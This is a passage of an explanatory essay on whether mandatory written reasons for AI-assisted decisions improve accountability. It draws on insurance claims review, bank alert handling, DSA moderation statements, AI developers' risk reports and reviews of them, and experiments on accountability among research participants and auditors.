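# Compulsory written reasons for AI-assisted decisions: do they improve accountability?

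## What is a compulsory written reason, and where is it used?

Many organisations use software to recommend a decision on a case and have a person confirm or reject the recommendation. Insurers do this with claims, banks with alerts about suspicious payments, and online platforms with posts that may break their rules. Some of these organisations also require the person to explain the decision in writing before it takes effect, and this explanation is a compulsory written reason. The requirement is meant to keep people from confirming or rejecting recommendations without thinking, and to give others something to question afterwards.

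In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a health insurer receives a claim for a scan of the lower back. Its software finds no record of the six weeks of physiotherapy that the insurer's guideline requires before such a scan, and recommends denial. A reviewer opens the claim, agrees and clicks "Deny". The system does not save the decision because the "Reason" box is empty. The reviewer types a sentence and tries again, and the system saves the decision.

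| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Scan of the lower back |
| Software's recommendation | Deny (score 0.91): no physiotherapy on file |
| Reviewer opens claim | 14:02:10 |
| Reviewer selects "Deny" | 14:02:31 |
| First attempt to save | 14:02:32, refused: reason field empty |
| Reason | "Does not meet guideline for medical necessity." |
| Record saved | 14:02:44 |

The check behind that refusal only looks for characters in the box and lets the record through if it finds any. A saved record therefore proves that a person or program entered characters, not that the reviewer opened the attached documents. If page nine of the file holds a physiotherapist's letter describing eight weeks of treatment, the denial is wrong, but the system still accepts the sentence. The stated reason may not be the real one either, because a reviewer with forty claims left before lunch may have simply followed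 the score. The check also does not establish whether the reviewer had the reason before deciding. Here the times show that the reviewer chose "Deny" 13 seconds before the record was complete and wrote the sentence only after the system refused to save, but the reviewer may have had the reason in mind all along.

A stricter check could require at least fifty characters or reject text identical to the previous entry. These rules would make an empty answer take more effort, but they wouldn't tie the reason to the case file. A reason that cites specific facts from the file would help more, such as "The guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy; the file records two sessions, on 3 and 10 March." A second person could compare that sentence with the documents and find any error. However, someone has to make the comparison, and the reviewer could have copied the sentence from the software's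 own explanation.

The denial is a *determination*, which means a recorded decision about a case. A risk rating or the closing of an alert would also be a determination. The score and proposed outcome are the *automated recommendation*. The *decider* is the person who records the determination and must write the reason, and a *reader* is anyone who reads it later, such as a supervisor, an inspector, a court or the patient. The *written reason* is a free-text explanation of this determination in this case. Research papers also call it a justification or rationale. A *mandatory field* is a text box that must contain some text before the system will save. If the reviewer had approved the scan against the software's advice, that would have been an *override*.

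The reviewer's actual sentence is *formulaic text*. It would fit thousands of denials equally well, so a reader learns little about this one. If the reviewer missed the letter on page nine because the score looked convincing, that is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences for it. By that definition, a text box cannot provide accountability unless someone with some power reads what is written in it.

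In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece that draws on his own experiments, Spatola (2026) argues that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgment. He asks whether agencies want officials to interpret a system's outputs or merely ratify them. Requiring a written reason is one attempt to make officials interpret the outputs, but they can still supply a reason while merely ratifying them.

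### How the rules differ

Organisations that require written reasons differ in when they require them. Under *unconditional justification*, the decider writes a reason for every determination, whether or not it follows the recommendation. Under *justification of disagreement*, the decider writes one only when overriding the recommendation. In the example above, the reviewer would not have had to explain the denial under a disagreement-only rule, but would have had to explain approving the scan. This rule requires much less writing, which suits busy departments, but it also means that agreeing with the software takes less effort than overriding it. Other rules depend on the outcome, so an insurer might require reasons for refusing a claim but not for paying one.

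A reviewer who writes an assessment before seeing the score leaves evidence of an independent view, whereas a later reader can't easily tell whether an assessment written afterwards is independent or just repeats the score. Designers must also decide whether to require the reason before the determination. A system that checks only on saving that the box has been filled in, as in the claim above, makes it easy to decide first and explain afterwards.

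Compulsory written reasons also differ in who reads them. A supervisor might check a sample each week, an inspector might open the file only after a complaint, or the reasons might be stored in a database that nobody consults. These arrangements look the same to the person making the decision, at least until someone questions one of their reasons.

Rules also differ in what happens when the reason is poor. A supervisor might return the case, an appeal body might set the decision aside, or nothing might happen. Decision-makers are likely to notice that a poor reason may go unchallenged for years, whereas software flags a blank box immediately.

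### What the reason is for

People defend these rules on three grounds, often without distinguishing them. One is that writing a reason is supposed to improve decisions by making the decider check more carefully. Any such improvement would remain even if someone deleted the text the next day, and the evidence for it would be a higher share of correct decisions.

Another aim of requiring written reasons is to create a record that lets an auditor reconstruct what the decider relied on, compare similar cases and find patterns across thousands of them. For this, the reasons must be true, specific and retrievable, but writing them need not change any decisions.

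The remaining aim is to give the person affected the explanation they are owed. The patient in the worked case needs to know that the insurer found no physiotherapy on file so that they can send in the letter. Whether this gives the patient any real power over the insurer depends largely on legal duties and rights of appeal.

A rule can serve one of these aims and fail the others. A note reading "Fails G4.2(b), PT < 6w" may be all that the insurer's auditor requires, but it is useless to the patient. A template letter can tell the patient in plain words which condition the insurer applied, even if the reviewer never opened the file. A private note that the reviewer writes before seeing the score might prevent the mistake, but nobody else can read it. So a claim that a written-reason rule "works" is hard to assess until its defender says which aim they mean.

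### Where organisations use it

**Claims review.** A human can sign off on an insurance denial with almost no review. In testimony to North Dakota's legislature, Hoerner (2025) relayed accounts from anonymous former employees of the insurer Cigna. They said an algorithm flagged tests and procedures that did not match those the company accepted for a diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the pace at 50 denials in 10 seconds. This is second-hand evidence about one company. Still, if a mandatory reason field accepted the same pasted sentence for all 50 denials, it would slow such a process only slightly.

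*AI-Generated Denials*, a student note in the *Columbia Law Review* on Medicare Advantage (the privately run plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people), opens with the case of Carol Clemens. According to a class-action complaint, she entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse, and ten days later her insurer refused to keep paying for it. A patient in that position needs a reason she can answer within days, because an audit the following year would come too late to help her.

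**Fraud and money-laundering alerts.** When a bank's monitoring software flags a payment, an analyst either closes the alert or escalates it for a suspicious activity report, the form in which US banks report possible crime to the government. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, stated jointly with four other regulators that banks are neither required nor expected to document a decision not to report. FinCEN had encouraged the practice in 2006 without requiring it. A US bank that makes its analysts explain every such decision is therefore following its own rule. If a bank chooses to document these decisions, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complex investigations. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* notes that a Treasury undersecretary had acknowledged banks' objection to "increasingly onerous"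 paperwork.

**Content moderation.** The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced what is probably one of the largest collections of compulsory reasons. Platforms must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons for each moderation intervention, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), and this duty has covered online platforms of every size since February 2024. The European Commission says platforms send these statements to the affected users and also submit them to a public database so that outsiders can scrutinise moderation.

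*API and Schema*, the European Commission's technical guide for platforms, says each submission to the database must describe the facts and circumstances behind the decision in free text of up to 5,000 characters. If a platform leaves this field out, the database returns an error and creates no statement. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that free-text fields let platforms give such facts in their own words. However, the guide's sample submission fills the field with "facts about the decision", and the sample response shows the database accepting it. The text is only a placeholder for programmers, but it shows that a check for an empty field can accept an entry that contains no facts.

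The same guide lets a platform send 100 statements in one API call. The platform must declare whether each decision was fully, partly or not at all automated, and the free text is compulsory in every case, so there can be a written reason for a decision that no person made. Platforms must also keep personal data out of the database, which may leave the public copy with less detail than the user needs to contest a removal. There are too many statements to read one by one. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of them from just eight very large platforms.

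When an AI developer decides whether its own models are safe enough to keep developing and deploying, the written reason is a long document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether, and if so why, the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

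Here the company's own promise makes the report compulsory, rather than software that blocks the save button. Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and make the final determination. The policy is unusually explicit about who reads the report. The board and a separate oversight trust receive it, at least 200 employees see an unredacted version, and the public gets a redacted one. The policy requires a full outside review when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The trust can also require an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's own review of the misalignment risk assessment, so software also contributes to the reasoning.

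Readers can check a written reason if it is specific enough. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the basis for the determination, which it could not have done if Anthropic had recorded only "below threshold". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reported that the determination rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the models had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests.

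Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters and downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The earlier text did not prevent the lapse, but readers could compare the new verdict with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

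Five days after that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's stock market filing of November 10, which bases the determination on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The July policy allows this because it counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. The day before, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The difference matters because the July policy automatically triggers a full outside review when a model covered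 by the report crosses the threshold, but the wording of that trigger does not mention the company crossing it on a forecast.

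## Why might writing a reason change a decision?

In the insurance example, the reviewer wrote the sentence too late to affect the choice. The requirement could still have affected it, because anyone who has used the system before knows the box is coming and may read the file more carefully. Psychologists who study accountability usually mean this kind of anticipation by the term. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) defines accountability as the expectation, stated or not, that someone may ask you to justify your beliefs, feelings or actions. This definition is looser than the one given earlier, because the person asking need not have the power to impose consequences.

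### How a reason could improve a decision

The simplest argument is that a reviewer who may have to explain the denial has more reason to take the time to read as far as page nine. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports an experiment with 85 judges and other legal professionals. They read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it and half suggesting otherwise. They could not take notes or go back. Everyone then rated how likely mismanagement was and wrote a justification, but only some expected to explain their judgment face to face to peers and professors. Those who expected this recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors, although they were no better at weighing the two sides in a connected argument.

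Both groups wrote a justification, so writing alone cannot explain the difference. In two earlier rounds, with 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, the researchers put the notice about accountability among the other information. Some participants missed or disregarded it, and it had no measurable effect. Claims reviewers could easily miss an on-screen warning that an auditor may read their reasons, too. An insurer may also gain less than the judges' result suggests, because the judges worked from memory and a claims reviewer can reopen the file.

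Writing a reason might also expose gaps in the evidence. A reviewer can feel sure that a claim fails the guideline without having checked each condition, but to write "the file records two sessions, on 3 and 10 March" they have to find the sessions. Formulaic text doesn't expose these gaps, because reviewers can write it without using any facts from the file.

The third argument is that a reason commits its writer to a rule. If two physiotherapy sessions are too few for this patient, they are too few for the next patient in the same position. A reviewer who approved a similar claim on Monday must find a relevant difference or admit that one of the decisions was wrong. A score of 0.91 doesn't commit the reviewer to a rule. However, the commitment only matters if someone compares reasons across cases, and a reviewer can avoid that comparison by writing a vaguer reason.

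### When expecting to explain helps

Accountability doesn't reliably improve judgment. Hall (2015) notes that researchers have linked it to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations, and that it can either weaken or strengthen cognitive biases. Much of the research is therefore about the conditions under which accountability helps or harms judgment.

The effect of writing a reason depends on when people write it and who they expect to read it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a nuclear freeze. Some expected to justify their views to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown politics. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others did so afterwards. The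 researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, giving a 1 to writers who saw only one side and a 3 to those who recognised different perspectives without connecting them.

| Expected audience | Complexity when writing before taking a position | Complexity when writing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
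| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to explain their views to a stranger thought in more complex ways if they wrote their thoughts down before committing to a position. If they wrote afterwards, the same expectation made their thoughts simpler, and they mostly listed points in their own favour. This happened even though they had known from the start that they would have to explain themselves. They were in a similar position to a reviewer who knows a reason is required but writes it only after deciding. However, the experiment can't show how carefully they thought before they chose, and a more complex view of capital punishment isn't necessarily more correct.

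When people who wrote first knew whether to expect a liberal or a conservative audience, they moved their stated positions towards that audience's views. Asking for the reason before the decision may therefore do little good if the decider already knows what the reader wants to hear. Employees usually have a fair idea of what their supervisor wants, and people go to some trouble to find out. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock observed that political leaders routinely spend significant time with pollsters.

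The effect of writing a reason also depends on what the reader judges. Under *process accountability*, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under *outcome accountability* they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, more thorough in searching for information and better at judging how likely they were to be right. One proposed explanation is that outcome accountability is more stressful because people can suffer for bad luck, while process accountability protects them as long as their method is defensible.

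A written-reason rule looks like process accountability, so these findings seem to favour it. However, Patil and colleagues point out that most of the experiments left participants unsure which procedures their evaluators approved of. Many organisations tell staff exactly which procedure to follow, so the safe choice is to follow it even if it is defective. A claims reviewer can satisfy the supervisor by citing the physiotherapy guideline, even when it suits the patient badly.

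The tone of the request may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and argue that people react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent. A form that can't be saved without a reason is plainly a demand, though how such signals affect decisions needs more research.

### A direct test with random requests for reasons

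Most experiments on process accountability compare it with outcome accountability, so they can't show whether one group did better or the other did worse. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) compared people who had to give reasons with people who did not.

A teacher marking an essay can weigh features such as coherence and style and add them up, or can recall similar essays and give a similar mark. The researchers expected that having to explain a judgment would push people towards weighing features. This should improve judgments when the features simply add up, but worsen them when the features interact in ways that make memory a better guide.

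In the first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate the toxicity of pictured bugs from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features interacted, which favoured relying on memory. Each person made 250 estimates and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also had to justify 20 of these estimates in writing, two chosen at random from every block of 25. The computer asked for the justification only after the estimate, so participants never knew in advance which estimates they would have to explain. They knew that another person would try to reproduce the estimate from their text, and that a closer match would improve their chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group instead entered how much toxin each feature contributed, and a control group did neither. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs, four times each, without feedback or justifications.

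The second experiment, with 110 people in Basel, compared only a justification group and a control group. This time the features simply added up:

toxicity = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

Each x is the size or number of one feature, from 0 to 5. Weighing the features works well here, so the researchers expected justification to help.

| | Experiment 1, with reasons | Experiment 1, control | Experiment 2, with reasons | Experiment 2, control |
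|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on new bugs (mg/l) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| People who seemed to weigh features | 49% | 44% | 78% | 87% |

Having to justify estimates did not measurably change accuracy or strategy. The groups that gave reasons did slightly worse, but the differences were small compared with the variation between people. For the new bugs in the second experiment, the data were about 11 times more likely if justification had no effect than if it improved accuracy. The evidence that it did no harm in that experiment is weaker, because a test for a difference in either direction during training was inconclusive.

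People were less confident on trials where they wrote a justification, expecting their estimate to be further from the truth than on the trials just before and after. The drop was small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and the group that only entered numbers did not show it. The researchers had not predicted the drop, but it appeared in both experiments. This gives some support to the idea that composing a reason exposes gaps. But participants had entered their estimate before they wrote the justification, and their doubts did not lead to better estimates later.

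The experiments also offer a test of whether giving reasons commits people to a rule. If it does, people who had given reasons should have judged the same bug more consistently when they saw it again, but they did not. The test is limited because nobody held them to an earlier reason, and they knew their reader would see the justifications in a different order.

These results count against the broad claim that having to explain a judgment makes people weigh information more systematically, but they are much weaker evidence about a mandatory reasons field in a claims office. Participants explained only 8% of their estimates, and Hoffmann and colleagues accept that this may have been too few to change the participants' habits. Everyone also earned money for accurate estimates, so the control group already had a reason to try hard. Perhaps most importantly, all the evidence was visible in the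 picture, so extra effort could not have uncovered anything like a physiotherapist's letter on page nine.

### How a reason can mislead

A supervisor would have learned little from the bug justifications. Participants rarely left the box empty, but only 70% of the justifications that raters sampled in the first experiment, and 56% in the second, contained any reason. The rest only described the bug. The quality of people's justifications was also almost unrelated to their accuracy, so a supervisor could not have used the text to identify the less accurate participants.

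One possible explanation is that people don't know why they judge as they do. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest this, citing Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling more than we can know*, and their data fit it loosely. Among justifications that gave reasons, about 8% of those from people who seemed to judge from memory mentioned earlier bugs, compared with 6% of those from people who seemed to weigh features. The instructions may partly explain why these mentions were rare, because they told participants to write for someone with no knowledge of the task, who would get little from a comparison with an earlier bug. Still, a claims reviewer who followed the score could sincerely write that the missing physiotherapy decided the claim, and an auditor would then have a false account of the decision.

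Attention to one's own reasoning may also make some judgments worse. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a 2011 study by DeCaro and others in which filming people made them worse at learning categories that were hard to capture in a rule, but not at learning those that followed one. People probably abandoned intuitive strategies that worked. An experienced fraud analyst who can tell that a payment looks wrong, but can't easily say why, might be at similar risk. But filming differs from writing, and the first bug experiment found no such harm from written justifications.

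People may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. Patil and colleagues describe a related finding that pressure to justify procedures made people more prone to the decoy effect, the tendency to prefer an option more strongly when a clearly inferior version of it is also available. The inferior version gives people a ready argument for the preferred option without making that option any better.

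A chance to explain can even encourage selfish choices, according to *The Joint Effect of Justification and Uncertainty on Real Earnings Management*. Accounting students played managers who could keep or drop a project. Dropping it always paid the manager more. The owners received 450 units if the manager dropped it. If the manager kept it, they had a 75% chance of receiving 520 units and a 25% chance of receiving 400, for an average of 490. The researchers told some managers the odds and showed others only a picture of a jar of coloured chips from which to guess them. Some managers also had to explain their decision to the owners in a text box.

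When managers knew the odds, 25% of those who had to explain their decision dropped the project, compared with 38% of those who did not. When they had to guess the odds, the figures were 58% and 32%. The proposed explanation is *moral licensing*, in which doing something that seems good, such as being open with the owners, makes people feel freer to act selfishly afterwards. Uncertainty makes this easier because managers can cite the risk as their reason. Of the 11 managers who had to guess the odds, gave the owners an explanation and dropped the project, seven told the owners about the risk of a bad outcome. Three of those seven later admitted to the researchers that they had wanted the money.

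This result is striking but fragile. The 58% comes from only 19 people, and the rise from 32% is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.080). Across both levels of uncertainty, explaining made no difference. The analysis left out 31 of the 135 students because they made mistakes on a quiz about the payoffs, and the reversal is no longer statistically significant when they are included.

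The same paper describes a 2019 experiment by Bentley that found the opposite. Participants were less likely to distort decisions for their own benefit when they knew their boss would read an explanation, even though the boss could not verify it. The paper attributes the different results to uncertainty, but the readers also differed. The boss in Bentley's experiment set participants' pay, whereas the owners in the project experiment could do nothing about a poor excuse, so only the boss could hold anyone to account under the definition used here.

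### How to tell the two cases apart

If a compulsory reason makes people check more carefully, they should take longer between opening a case and choosing an outcome. If it only makes them defend a choice they have already made, most of the extra time should come between choosing the outcome and saving the record.

| What to look at | If reasons improve decisions | If reasons mainly defend them |
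|---|---|---|
| Which decisions change | Mistaken ones, whether the correction means following the software or overriding it | Those where another choice is easier to defend |
| Effect of the reader's known views | Little, because the evidence decides | Decisions drift towards what the reader wants |
| Unclear cases | Large gains, because careful checking matters most there | More self-serving choices, because excuses are easier to find |
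| Link between reasons and accuracy | Specific reasons tend to accompany correct decisions | Wrong decisions come with equally good reasons |

Whether anyone reads the reason also matters. If composing it improves decisions, a private note should help too. If the benefit comes from expecting questions, as the experiment with judges suggests, it should fade once deciders learn that nobody asks any. Lower confidence is consistent with both explanations, but it may not change the decision. A reviewer who begins to doubt a denial may go back and find the letter, or may write a more cautious sentence and deny the claim anyway.

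## What have experiments with auditors found?

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are reliable. Much of this work requires judging things like whether a customer will pay a debt or whether a manager's explanation for a jump in profit is plausible. Auditors write down the basis for these judgments, and a more senior auditor reads it before the firm signs its report. They are therefore used to giving reasons to a critical reader, unlike the people who judged pictures of bugs. The experiments described here gave auditors no automated recommendation, so they tested writing and review alone.

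The results are easy to misread because researchers measure different things. *Consensus* is how closely auditors agree when they see the same evidence. *Accuracy* is how close they come to the right answer, or to experts' answers if nobody knows the right one. *Effort* is how much work they do, measured by things like longer notes or more tests. *Defensibility* is how well a judgment stands up when a court or inspector examines it later. Auditors can agree on a wrong answer or document it at length, so more consensus or effort doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy.

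### Why auditors write reasons

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of listed companies. It adopted a documentation standard in 2004, then called Auditing Standard No. 3 and now AS 1215. *AS 1215* defines audit documentation as "the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions". The record must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

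Under the standard, auditors must also record any information they have identified on a significant issue that contradicts their final view, and a team member who disagrees with a conclusion should document the disagreement. The firm keeps the file for seven years. Once the firm has closed the file, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. An auditor's spoken explanation alone can't prove that they did work the file does not show.

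These rules require far more than a mandatory field does, and several people may check whether the auditor has met them. Supervisors read the file during the audit, the following year's team may use it to plan, and inspectors use it to judge whether the audit met the standards. Many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230) or a national version of it, such as the UK's.

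Auditors can still treat documentation as a formality. Goldman, Landes and Mayes describe an auditor of a US retirement plan who had to test whether the right people were taking part in it. He signed off that step of the audit programme without documenting any of the evidence, and believed this was enough. They say a signature is rarely sufficient under AU-C 230, another US documentation standard, which also requires auditors to document the significant professional judgments behind a conclusion.

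### What expecting a review changes

Johnson and Kaplan (1991) asked professional auditors to assess the risk that each of 20 inventory items would become obsolete. They told one group that someone would review their judgments and ask them to explain, and told the other that their judgments were anonymous. The auditors who expected a review agreed with one another more. They also had more *self-insight*: their account of how they weighed the evidence was closer to how they actually weighed it. The abstract reports no result for accuracy, so their judgments may not have been more accurate.

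If expecting questions makes auditors better at describing their own judgment, their written reasons may be more reliable accounts of how they decided than the justifications in the bug experiments were.

However, the accountable auditors had to document their justifications, knew that a partner would review them and had to defend their judgments in a small group (Hegazy and Kamareldawla, 2024, *The Impact of Audit Review and Related Accountability on Auditor Performance*). The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from writing.

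A 2006 experiment by DeZoort and others, summarised by Hegazy and Kamareldawla, comes closer to separating these pressures. Auditors judged *materiality*, the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts, under one of four conditions: anonymity, review, justification or feedback. Those in the justification and feedback conditions made more cautious judgments and varied less than those in the other two. Having to justify a judgment therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of knowing someone will review it. The benefit was again consensus, along with caution, and neither guarantees accuracy. An auditor who treats every small error as material may have too little time left for larger problems.

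Hegazy and Kamareldawla report that Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995) found that auditors who expected a review wrote more justifications than those who did not, but the types of justification did not differ.

Writing more doesn't necessarily remove a bias. Glover (1997) studied the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant information weakens people's response to the evidence that matters. Auditors who were held accountable wrote more notes but were about as prone to the effect as those who weren't, so a supervisor who took longer notes as a sign of careful judgment would have been misled.

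Effort is more useful when it goes into finding evidence. Asare and others (2000) found that auditors who expected a superior to review their work ran more tests, and more kinds of tests. An insurer would want claims reviewers to do the same. More tests give an auditor more chances to find an error, but the auditor still has to recognise it.

How the review takes place also matters. Hegazy and Kamareldawla describe two studies, from 2004 and 2009, in which auditors who expected to meet their reviewer face to face felt more accountable and made better judgments about whether a client could stay in business than those who expected an electronic review. In a 2010 study by Payne and others, auditors who expected an interactive review examined the evidence more thoroughly and were better at spotting a warning sign of fraud. These are some of the most encouraging results for accuracy, but they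 come from auditors who expected a conversation with their reviewer. A reason typed into a form for a supervisor to read on a screen is closer to the electronic review, which produced the weaker judgments.

Accountability can reduce some biases but not others, and Kennedy (1993, 1995) tried to identify when it works. Tan and Kao (1999) found that accountability improved auditors' performance on complex tasks when they had the necessary knowledge and problem-solving ability. This makes sense if accountability mainly increases effort, because effort can correct a careless reading but can't supply knowledge the auditor lacks.

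Auditors' earlier commitments also bias their judgment. Phang and Fargher (2019) found that asking auditors to justify their process reduced this bias more than asking them to justify their final decision. This agrees with the research on process accountability and suggests that "How did you check this?" may be a better prompt than "Why did you decide this?"

Hegazy and Kamareldawla ran an experiment with senior auditors in Egypt, who assessed the risks at a client and chose the type of audit report. Expecting a review had no statistically significant effect. The auditors who expected one came somewhat closer to a benchmark and were more cautious about fraud, but these differences may be due to chance. The researchers attribute the result to weak regulation, which they argue puts too little pressure on auditors. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment in a country with stricter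 enforcement.

### How the format of a reason changes the judgment

Organisations that require written reasons must also choose a format for them. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three formats and found that the choice affected the judgments of both the auditors who wrote the memos and the supervisors who read them. A *supporting* memo gives evidence for the auditor's conclusion. A *balanced* memo gives the important evidence on both sides. A *component* memo does the same for each part of the task, so it looks the most thorough. Auditors who wrote component memos recorded the most evidence but gave the lowest ratings of fraud risk, even though the case came from a real client that had experienced fraud.

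A later experiment tested whether those low ratings were mistakes. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis paired 108 auditors from large international firms. Each pair had a preparer, with about four years' experience on average, and a supervisor, with almost nine. The preparer read 126 pieces of evidence about a client's *control environment*, the management attitudes and arrangements that help prevent fraud. The client was again modelled on a company that had suffered a fraud.

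Each preparer wrote a memo in one of the three formats and then rated ten possible problem areas from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). People involved in the real audit had identified four of the ten as serious weaknesses, and three outside audit partners confirmed this. Supervisors read the case, the memo and the preparer's ratings before giving their own.

| | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Component memo |
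|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence in the memo | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Of these, favourable to the client | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Preparers' rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Preparers' distance from the experts' ratings | 1.69 | 1.64 | 2.89 |
| Supervisors' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

The longest memos accompanied the least accurate judgments. Agoglia and colleagues suggest that because even a troubled company does most things properly, an auditor who documents every component collects many favourable facts, and the few serious weaknesses then carry less weight. The averages support this explanation. Writers of component memos recorded about 18 pieces of evidence that were not favourable, compared with about 13 in each of the other formats, but still rated the weaknesses as less serious.

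All three groups gave similar ratings to the client's six strengths, so preparers in the other two groups weren't just more suspicious of everything. More surprisingly, accuracy was not measurably better with the balanced memo than with the supporting memo, even though asking for evidence on both sides seems like an obvious way to prevent one-sided thinking.

Every group in the experiment wrote a memo, so the results can't show whether any of these formats is better than writing nothing. The experiment also used a single company with serious problems. A format that leads auditors to milder judgments might do better with a company whose apparent weaknesses turned out to be harmless.

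Supervisors corrected much of the difference between formats, and their average ratings did not differ significantly by format. Their experience seems to explain the correction. Among supervisors who read component memos, the more experienced half rated the weaknesses 3.79 on average, while the less experienced half rated them 5.03, closer to their preparers' ratings. If the groups were equal in size, each half contained only about nine people. The supervisors also rated their own experience, and the researchers could not assign it at random. Even so, the result suggests that a knowledgeable reader with access to the evidence can catch mistakes that a thorough-looking memo hides.

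A claims form with a separate box for every condition in a guideline resembles a component memo. The form might prevent a reviewer from forgetting a condition, but six satisfactory answers could also make one serious problem look smaller. An insurer would have to test the form on claims with known answers to find out which effect is larger.

An auditor can describe a risk in words, such as "somewhat possible", or give it a probability. *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (Piercey, 2006), a doctoral dissertation, examines how auditors use language to reach a conclusion they prefer. According to its abstract, verbal assessments were more biased than numerical ones but also more justifiable, and documentation requirements may have unintended effects when auditors assess risk in words. Piercey returned to the comparison in a 2011 journal article.

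One likely reason is that a vague phrase is hard to prove wrong. "Somewhat possible" could describe a 10% risk or a 40% risk, so an auditor can choose the phrase that suits the preferred conclusion and defend it whatever happens. Here the more defensible wording is the less accurate one. Asking for a number next to a written reason might make the reason easier to check.

### Writing for a supervisor whose views are known

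Auditors might be less likely than the people in the political-views experiment to conform to an audience whose views they know, since their profession expects them to be independent. But they depend on their supervisors for promotion.

Duh, Chang and Chen (2007), in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, summarise three earlier experiments in which auditors did adapt:

- Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) gave auditors a client facing possible losses from a lawsuit. Those who answered to the client and knew its preference chose a clean audit opinion. Those who answered to a partner known to prefer a *qualified* opinion, which tells investors about a problem, chose that.
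- Peecher (1996) found that auditors thought a client's explanation more plausible if their firm encouraged them to draw on the client's insights, but only when the client had a reputation for integrity.
- Turner (2001) asked auditors to review whether a client's customers would pay their debts. Those whose supervisor tended to believe clients examined less evidence and let the client's explanation guide their search. When they did not know the supervisor's preference, they generally behaved as if the supervisor were sceptical.

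Turner's result is probably the most important of the three for a written-reason rule, because the supervisor's views affected the search for evidence. A supervisor might find every sentence in the finished memo accurate and still be unable to tell what the auditor would have found by searching longer. The result also suggests a benefit in sending reasons to a reader whose views the writer doesn't know.

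Duh and colleagues then tested whether the kind of task matters. They recruited 136 auditors from a large firm in Taiwan, who averaged less than two years' experience. Some did an *analytical review*, which means looking for unexpected changes in the accounts. The client, a semiconductor maker, had a sharp rise in its profit margin, which its manager attributed to a new mix of products and better technology. Other auditors checked the client's purchasing controls, where the prices on two of 32 orders didn't match the invoices. The client said the supplier had raised its prices after the orders went out.

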